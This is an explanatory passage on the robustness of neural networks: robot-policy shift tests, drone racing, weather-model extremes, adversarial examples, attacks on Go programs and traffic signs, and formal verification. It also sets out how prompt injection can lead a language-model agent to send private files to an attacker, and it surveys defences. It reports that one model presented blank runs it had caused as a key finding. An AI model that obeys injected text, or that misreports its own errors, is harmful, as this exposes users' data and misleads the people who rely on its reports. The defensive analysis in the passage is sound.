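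The scores under changed lighting look reassuring partly because the robot has a second camera on its wrist. Close to the object, that camera's picture changes little with the light. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

A robot policy that barely uses its instructions can look robust if it is tested only on reworded ones. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only about 16 points when a language model rewrote its instructions. Fei and colleagues then removed the instructions entirely, and its success rate barely changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they instead changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm typically still went for the original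 object. The policy had learned which movement goes with which scene, and it had seldom needed the instructions during training.

Zhou and colleagues found other forms of the same behavior. When they removed the salad dressing from the table, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. It also carried out the usual task when its instruction was a string of random letters. Moving the objects or altering the task reduced policies' scores from above 90% on the ordinary benchmark to nearly zero.

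These results look much worse than the 58% to 74% that the stronger policies in the table reach under changed layouts, but a changed layout covers different things in the two benchmarks. *LIBERO-Plus* includes scenes where the target has moved, but also scenes with extra objects added, which several policies successfully ignore. *LIBERO-PRO* moves the objects the robot has to handle. For OpenVLA and π0, success collapsed once the displacement passed 0.2 units (probably metres, so about the span of a hand). π0.5, a successor to π0 with more varied training data, kept some success up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, it succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

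### What more varied demonstrations fixed

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by further training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations they had generated with varied scenes. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. The test scenes and the new training scenes came from the same generating process, so the camera result shows that the policy can learn to handle a kind of variation its engineers have thought of. Even with that advantage, it still handled changed starting poses poorly.

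The policy in *ΔWAM* has a different design and did much better from changed starting poses, completing 96.2% of tasks after learning from the official demonstrations alone. It did worse than π0 under changed layouts, although it did better on the unchanged tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to what it currently observes, whereas most policies use fixed coordinates. That policy completed 82.1% of tasks under changed layouts but only 66.0% from changed starting poses. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did no worse when instructions were reworded, but its score fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. So the policies of 2026 are considerably more robust than those of 2025, but they are vulnerable to different changes, and their scores on the unchanged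 tasks don't show which ones.

In real environments, several conditions also change at once. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of six changes and found that pairs did more damage than their separate effects would predict. Suppose one change leaves a policy with 80% of its normal success rate and another leaves it with 50%. If the effects simply multiplied, both changes together would leave it with 40%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this method predicts. A developer who tests each change separately will therefore overestimate how well a policy works when, for example, the room is dark and the camera is crooked.

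### Homes the robot had never entered

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, ran all its experiments for *π0.5* (2025) in places that were absent from the training data. It used mock homes for the measured comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic trial. The robot, a mobile base with arms, did tasks such as tidying bedrooms and cleaning kitchens. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about a hundred, the robot did roughly as well in the mock homes as a version that had trained in them.

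This is evidence against the view that learned policies only replay memorised movements, because a kitchen in a new home differs from earlier kitchens in layout, lighting, furniture and camera angles all at once. Yet π0.5 often failed when Zhou and colleagues moved objects on a simulated table, probably because the version they tested had been trained further on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations, which reward memorising positions. The same family of models did better in LIBERO-Plus, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives π0.5 an overall score of 84.6%, the best of the fourteen policies compared. Robustness is a property of a particular set of weights, so a customer who fine-tunes a robust policy on a narrow set of fifty demonstrations may lose some of it.

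Three homes is also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, a robot that does well in only 37% of homes would do well in all three about one time in twenty. Running more trials in the same kitchens doesn't help much, because they don't show how the robot would cope with a new kitchen. Mistakes in tidying are also usually easy to recover from. A robot that drops a sponge loses a few seconds and can try again. In the terms of the DAgger analysis, most mistakes have a small *u*.

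Physical Intelligence's next major system, π\*0.6 (November 2025), used a remedy related to DAgger, learning from its own attempts on the job and from people who stepped in to correct it. According to the company, this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. That improvement is valuable in a laundry, but reducing a failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion would take more than twenty successive halvings.

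### Drone racing

Drone racing is far less forgiving of a policy's mistakes, because the drones fly through gates at motorway speeds and a slip usually ends in a crash. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. The team trained Swift's policy by trial and error in a simulator, which they corrected using data from real flights.

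Before the race, a motion-capture system, a ring of external cameras that measures a drone's position very precisely, supplied the data for those corrections. Kaufmann and colleagues also warned that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from how they had in training, for example if the lighting changed. Swift's policy was trained for one track. According to *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), champion-beating racing policies fail on track layouts they haven't trained on and need complete retraining for each one, while a human pilot needs a few practice laps.

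Later teams stopped using the external cameras. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The opponents also differed between the two arenas, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the equipment.

A stronger test was a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers built the drones, chose the hall and the track, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had one forward-looking camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. The drone completed two laps of eleven gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 100 kilometres an hour and knocked out three human world champions in succession. None of the three recorded a finishing time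 against it, and in the final the drone didn't record one either.

To prepare for unfamiliar hardware, the Delft team varied nearly all the physical properties of the simulated drone, such as drag and motor response, by 40% or 50% when training most of its policies. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces sometimes went outside even a 30% band around the expected values, and the drone still flew stably. The network clearly coped with conditions beyond its designers' best model. But the system adapted to an unfamiliar track partly because the team had a map of the gates, trained new policies during the competition and recalibrated the camera after crashes.

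Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not reliably predict real crashes because the simulator left out errors in the drone's visual estimate of its own position. The most reliable policy succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88.4%), and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development or hardware problems. In a separate race with four drones in the air, the Delft drone came third because it had no means of avoiding collisions, which a policy doesn't learn from 50% variations in the drag coefficient.

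### Cyclones missing from the training data

The experiments so far compare familiar conditions with less familiar ones, but researchers rarely know exactly what was in the training data. In weather forecasting, researchers can control what the training data contain, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

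Sun and colleagues trained four versions of FourCastNet, a network that predicts the weather a few hours ahead and then uses that prediction as its next input. They trained the first on all the global weather data for 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. For the third, they removed those cyclones only in the North Atlantic, and for the fourth, only in the western Pacific. They then tested all four on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

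The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones. Sun said that it forecast a storm, but always at about Category 2. The versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill. The network could apply what it had learned from strong cyclones in other regions, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. All four versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual score did not reveal that one of them would badly understate a Category 5 cyclone.

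The same group found this pattern in a real event, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Its rainfall was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network, predicted it eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues traced the success to training data on similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world, and found no sign that the network had extrapolated from weaker ones.

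Physics-based models, the alternative to learned ones, compute the weather from equations that hold for strong storms as well as weak ones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that the European weather centre's physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading learned models did. The learned models' errors grew the further an event exceeded the previous record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from China, predicted the paths of cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare ones that turned suddenly.

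Newer learned models have reduced this weakness, or at least changed its form. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models on 178 tropical cyclones, each producing a range of possible forecasts. The two versions built for operational use improved on the European centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because most of the 178 cyclones presumably resembled storms in the training data. The 2026 paper also reports that these models predicted a range of storm intensities close to that in their main training data, even after further training on another source. The main data set's coarse grid understates the strongest winds, so the models seem to have learned to understate them too.

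The learned model therefore forecasts better than the physics-based model on most days, but it may do worse during a record storm. Forecasters can run both and treat a large disagreement as a warning. Self-driving cars have no equally good equations for predicting how pedestrians behave.

### Benchmark scores and real office work

Giving large language models a job is a looser version of the same test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this with its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,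 both averaged 65%.

A month later Epoch tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees.

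An index can hide such a gap, just as average accuracy hid the results on the night photographs. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the previous pair, only two points apart on the index, had opposite strengths. Real tasks also include setting up the work, which benchmarks usually do in advance. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

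The 17-point difference doesn't measure how much worse either model does outside the benchmark, because Epoch's tasks differ from benchmark questions in almost every respect and the percentages measure different things. Epoch also used only 11 tasks, so gaps of about 50 points on four of them would be enough to produce the whole difference. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from other fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. An employer would have to try both models on its own work to know which is better for it.

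### From planned changes to unplanned ones

Broader training has widened the range of conditions that networks can handle, in some cases greatly, but the range still has limits. The wider range helps a lot in practice. A car trained on ten times as many kinds of street will encounter unfamiliar ones less often, so its failure rate per hour should fall even if it handles those no better than before. But larger training sets also make the limits harder to find. Engineers can look through 90,000 photographs and notice that hardly any show snow, which they couldn't do with 400 million.

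Testing more kinds of change only partly makes up for this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Networks that coped well with artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, were often no better than others on natural ones, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A good result under one change is therefore weak evidence about a different change, but much stronger evidence about further cases of the same change, provided the testers choose cases fairly. Trials in a hundred randomly chosen homes would support an estimate for other homes in the same country, but testers cannot draw such a sample of the unforeseen situations in an open environment.

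Withholding data comes closest to testing a network on the unexpected, because the experimenters know about the missing cases but the network has no examples of them. The makers of the pedestrian classifier could remove every photograph of a wheelchair user, retrain the network, and check whether it still finds wheelchair users and how confident its answers are. If it misses them, it can't handle cases that differ this much from its training data. Success would be harder to interpret, because wheelchair users look somewhat like cyclists and people on benches, who are still in the data, and the next missing case may not resemble anything there.

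## Experiments with an adversary

When experimenters remove wheelchair users from the training data, they choose the gap they test the network on. An adversary also chooses the gap, but looks for the one that does the most harm.

If the pedestrian classifier fails on one street photograph in a hundred million, a tester who tries a million random ones has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. But an attacker with a graphics card that classifies 3,000 images a second can try a hundred million in about nine hours, and can expect to find a failure without knowing how the network works. He can then print the picture and show it to every car that uses the same network. The limit on how far errors could rise as night photographs became more common doesn't apply, because he can make that one picture as common as he likes.

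An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a network make a mistake. Researchers usually start from a picture that the network labels correctly and change it as little as possible. They can usually work out which changes will succeed from the network's weights, instead of searching blindly.

### Ten thousand small changes

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers according to whether the score is positive. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels provides 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose half the weights are +0.01, half are −0.01, and a positive score means "pedestrian". Pictures of random pixels would mostly score within 0.3 of zero, so a score of 0.5 indicates a pedestrian fairly clearly.

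The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the range from black to white and hard to see. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier's output changes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian".

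If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of the changes would cancel out. The standard deviation of the total would be 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01, so the 0.5 drop needed to change the answer would be 50 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a drop is below e^−1250, or about 10^−543. Testing with random noise would almost certainly never find this failure, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can produce it immediately.

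Changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by as much as ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|), where the *w*s are the weights. With weights of equal size, this worst case is √*n* times the typical effect of random changes of the same size, so pictures with more pixels give the attacker a bigger advantage. The classifier is vulnerable because it relies a little on very many inputs. One that used only 100 pixels, with weights of ±0.1, would give random pictures the same spread of scores, but the same attack would shift its score by only 0.1, too little to endanger the pedestrian.

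Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that small changes to an input can fool deep networks because the networks often respond to such changes roughly linearly. An attacker can work out how to adjust an image's pixels with the same calculation that a training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Attackers don't always need access to the weights, because an image altered to fool one network often fools another trained independently.

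### Training against the worst case

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which uses attacked images during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as an optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: the sum, over all training examples (*x*, *y*), of max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*), where the maximum is over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here *f*_θ is the network with weights θ, *L* is the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and ε is the radius, the largest change the defence is meant to withstand. ‖δ‖ is the size of a change, most commonly measured as the largest change to any single colour value. For each image, the algorithm first searches for the change within the radius that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It can only approximate the worst change, usually with a few steps of an attack, and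 even that can make training 3 to 30 times slower.

For a linear classifier, the worst change can be calculated exactly. It reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours weights with a small sum and tends to discard inputs that each help only a little. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) showed that this can reduce ordinary accuracy.

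In a simplified version of their example, one input indicates the right label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs leans towards the right label by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of those 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.06 towards the wrong label shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that must withstand this attack does best to ignore the 10,000 weak inputs, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

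In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of real adversarially trained networks with that of normally trained ones of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Many of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons used networks that matched only approximately.

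### Six years of progress on RobustBench

Bunzel took his networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each network with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under all of these attacks within the radius. In the comparisons below, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 3%) on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 1.6%) on ImageNet.

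| Data set | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normally trained | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best in leaderboard's 2018 entries | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best of 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best of 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best of 2024, still the leader | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet | Best earlier network in Wang and colleagues' comparison | 78.9 | 59.6 |
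| ImageNet | Leader in Bunzel's data | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues' largest network | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The ImageNet leader's reported robust accuracy may be slightly too high. Its developers added a filtering step to an already trained network, and when they did the same on CIFAR-10, a stronger attack cut robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. Wang and colleagues did much better than the leader by training a billion-weight network on more than a billion web images. Bunzel didn't analyse their network, but Wang and colleagues used the same radius and attacks.

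This is real progress, especially as ordinary accuracy rose too. Still, an attacker can make the most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassify about 26 images in 100, including six it gets wrong without an attack. Bunzel puts the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, so without an attack the most robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the most accurate one. He also notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. It isn't clear whether researchers have reached a limit or moved on to other problems.

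The figures apply only to the stated kind of change. When Wang and colleagues limited the total change across all pixels instead of the largest change to any one pixel, their biggest network's robust accuracy was 46.7%, and earlier networks did worse. The network had never been trained against this kind of attack, but a real attacker could use it.

Robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack is. A weak attack makes a weak defence look strong, and many published defences have benefited from this. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 of them in 2020, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, and eight scored more than 30 points lower. Some defences hide the slopes that an attacker follows to find failures, but don't remove the failures. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko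 and colleagues therefore restrict the leaderboard to designs on which standard attacks are likely to work, which excludes networks that add randomness to their calculations.

Newer defences have had the same trouble. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, designed attacks for one defence and cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The first version of their report had a bug that made the changes to the images ten times larger than the rules allowed, so attackers' claims need checking as well. A failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find a failure, whereas a mathematical proof, where one exists, rules out any successful attack within the radius.

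### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

Attacks on image classifiers may work only because the networks aren't good enough yet, since they still make many ordinary mistakes. Go can test this idea because the best programs are far stronger than any human. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and the Korean Go world had still expected him to lose, according to 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

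KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits* per move, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the weights.

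The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Yet it plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The attack could still win even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand and beat several other superhuman programs.

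KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the program soon defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternately trained an attacker to beat the program and the program to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the network with a vision transformer, which combines information from the whole board more directly. KataGo's original network combines information from small neighbourhoods first, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

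The table gives the results of attackers trained or retrained against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91 |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
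| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

All but the first of these attackers used some version of the ring. The first found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program from the arms race won only 4% when that program used 4,096 visits of search per move. A different attacker, with about a quarter of the program's training budget, did well at high search. Each defence also worked well against previously encountered attacks. But even after thousands of examples, the program didn't recognise variations of the ring that a human player would recognise after seeing it a few times.

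In a comment on the research group's article *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer advised against reading much into the particular form of ring that each attacker found. But the variations matter to a defender, because training the program on one form left it vulnerable to the next.

Later evidence is weaker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, it reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The mixed design therefore seems to recognise rings better, but the attacker in a recorded game can't adapt to it. The programs that Tseng and colleagues defeated had also done well against the old attacks.

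KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A rating based on normal opponents can't reveal this pattern, because normal opponents almost never play for a ring. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and a copy with the same blind spot doesn't exploit it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause but haven't shown it. Similarly, a car's good record among ordinary drivers is little evidence of how it would respond to someone who has bought the same car and spent a year looking for something that makes it brake.

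Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in less orderly settings. Go favours the defender in some ways, since the attacker has only a few hundred legal moves and robustness need not reduce ordinary skill. But it also favours the attacker, who chooses every second move of a long game and can practise against an unchanging copy of the system. Few people on a road have that much influence over a self-driving car's input. The experiments still show that a system with average skill far above the human level can have a weakness that a human can exploit.

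### Altered traffic signs on real roads

An attack on a car has to work despite printing, distance, changing light and a moving camera, none of which affects an attack on a stored image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The researchers, who had no access to the system's inner workings, altered speed-limit signs in ways meant to be inconspicuous to people, and the signs consistently fooled a production car's system in real driving.

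One vulnerable car doesn't show that most cars are vulnerable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial systems. Researchers had previously tried most of these attacks only on academic networks. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but that success mostly didn't carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than laboratory results had suggested.

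The study identifies *spatial memorisation* as a likely reason. Many commercial systems remember a sign they have recognised, even if it seems to vanish from a later image. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to hide it in every image as the car approaches. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 95% of images, which would be its score in a laboratory test on single images. If the camera took 30 usable images and they were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

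Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If a picture passes for a speed-limit sign in only 5% of images, the chance that the system accepts it at least once in 30 is 79%, and the car may then remember a sign that doesn't exist. A designer can prevent some of this by requiring several detections in a row before the system stores a sign, which makes real signs slower to register. (Successive images aren't independent, so these percentages show only the direction of the effect.)

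The commercial results support the reply to Lewis and Denning, because the car as a whole was harder to fool than its classifier. The manufacturers probably added the memory to cope with passing lorries and glare, but it also obstructed attackers. However, an average over many systems shouldn't reassure the owner of one that fails every time, since an attacker can choose which model to target. Misreading a sign also doesn't lead directly to a crash, because many cars only display the speed limit to a human driver, and others compare it with a map.

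### Hostile text for language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. It reads web pages, messages and documents written by strangers. The model receives its owner's instructions and the strangers' words as one stream of text, and nothing in its basic design reliably separates the two. Someone who can put text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

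This attack is easier to carry out than the one on a traffic sign. The attacker needs no special equipment and can stay in another country, and one web page may reach thousands of agents. If an agent can read private files and send messages, the attacker could try to steal the files by having the agent send them to him.

Developers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and add filters that look for suspicious text. Both stop many known attacks. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences for language models, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations of most of the twelve, attackers' success rates had been near zero. The twelve included defences against users who misuse a model as well as against hostile text, and newer models may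 resist better. Still, Croce and Hein found the same pattern with images, so a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can then do. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need permission to send email. If a task requires both, the designer can have the agent settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, or have one model read the untrusted text while another, which never sees that text, chooses the actions. Ordinary software can also check where each piece of information came from and block private data from going to an address that came from a web page. The agent can wait for a person to approve payments and deletions.

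These designs lower *q* in the earlier formula, the chance that nothing prevents the harm after the network has erred. They also limit the damage when an agent does something unintended without an attacker. But they make the agent less useful. An assistant that may never act on the contents of an email can't carry out a request to "do what Anna asks in her message". People who must approve fifty actions a day may also stop reading them. And the limits don't stop a hostile page from putting false statements into a summary, which can do harm if someone relies on it.

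### Whether the threat is realistic

Many experiments on images assume an attacker who can alter every pixel a camera records but must keep each change invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objects to this assumption. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, and has no obvious reason to care whether passers-by would still recognise it. Even a network with excellent robust accuracy would then miss the sign. On this view, the leaderboards measure progress on a problem that few real attackers pose.

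A common reply is that the attacks are useful even if nobody carries them out, because they show what a network relies on. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They altered training photographs very slightly so that an existing network put them in the wrong category, and then relabelled each photograph with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. So the faint patterns added by the alterations do help to predict the category in ordinary photographs, like the 10,000 weak inputs in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, but a small change can reverse them.

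If a network depends on such patterns, a new camera or different weather might disturb them even without an attacker. The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training cures this dependence. It helped on average across many kinds of disturbance, but on simulated fog, Croce and colleagues found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network was right 74% of the time and three adversarially trained ones between 22% and 39%. Using adversarial training to prepare a car for bad weather could therefore make the car worse in fog.

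Adversarial training also does not make networks see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the images generated to make it disagree with another. That figure is mostly a result of the design, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average had to be 50%.

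Their test of 17 other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the images, is more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap will be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen to be difficult for this kind of network. But it shows that networks trained to resist tiny changes still differ from human vision in other ways.

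The reply is therefore right about what attacks reveal, but robust accuracy still doesn't measure safety in ordinary use. An attack shows that a failure exists and sometimes suggests why. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen without an attacker, which for the linear classifier was almost never.

How realistic an attacker is depends on the use. People who send spam or try to take over agents can make thousands of anonymous attempts and profit from one success, so developers of spam filters and agents should expect attackers to adapt. Someone who tampers with a road sign has to visit it in person and risk arrest, usually for no gain. A car maker still has reason to test altered signs, but it should also check what its cars do when a sign is missing, which happens without any attacker.

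## Proofs about trained networks

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set, including inputs that are untested, rare or chosen by an attacker. It is the best answer to Lewis and Denning's claim that nobody can know how a network will respond to a new situation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that engineers verify use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with two inputs, two such units and one output:

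*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* is always below −0.1. The engineer can't test every input, because there are infinitely many.

*Interval arithmetic* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Both are always positive, so the two units pass them on unchanged. The upper bound on *y* is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the lower bound is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. This range contains every possible *y*, but it doesn't prove the claim.

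The range is too wide because the method does not account for the inputs the two units share. For *y* to reach 0, *x*₁ would have to be 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second. If the engineer keeps the formulas instead of the ranges, *x*₁ cancels out and *y* = −2*x*₂, which lies between −0.6 and −0.2 and so proves the claim. Both methods are forms of *bound propagation*, and a failed proof may mean only that the bounds were loose.

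Cancelling is harder when a unit is sometimes on and sometimes off. Let *x*₁ start at 0.2 instead of 0.4, so that *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.5. A *relaxation* replaces the bent graph of the first unit with straight lines that enclose it. Over this range, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (5/6)(*z* + 0.1), which joins the two ends of the graph. Putting that line into the formula for *y* gives

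*y* ≤ 1/12 − *x*₁/6 − 11*x*₂/6,

which is at most −0.133. The relaxation therefore still proves that *y* is below −0.1. It can't prove that *y* is below −0.15, although this is also true.

*Case-splitting* can prove that *y* is below −0.15. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the first unit is on and *y* = −2*x*₂, which is at most −0.2. If *x*₁ is smaller, the unit is off and *y* = −(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is at most −0.3.

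*Branch and bound* combines these steps. The program computes a bound for the whole input set, and if that bound doesn't prove the rule, it splits a unit into its two cases or cuts the input set into pieces. It discards every part for which the bound now works and keeps splitting the rest, until nothing remains or it finds an input that breaks the rule. With the input set cut up, even interval arithmetic can prove the rule. In the original example, it gives *y* ≤ −0.13 on each of three equal strips of *x*₁. Cutting the input set works well with a handful of inputs, but halving each pixel's range in a 10,000-pixel photograph produces 2^10,000 pieces, so for images verifiers mostly split units.

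### Aircraft that must turn away

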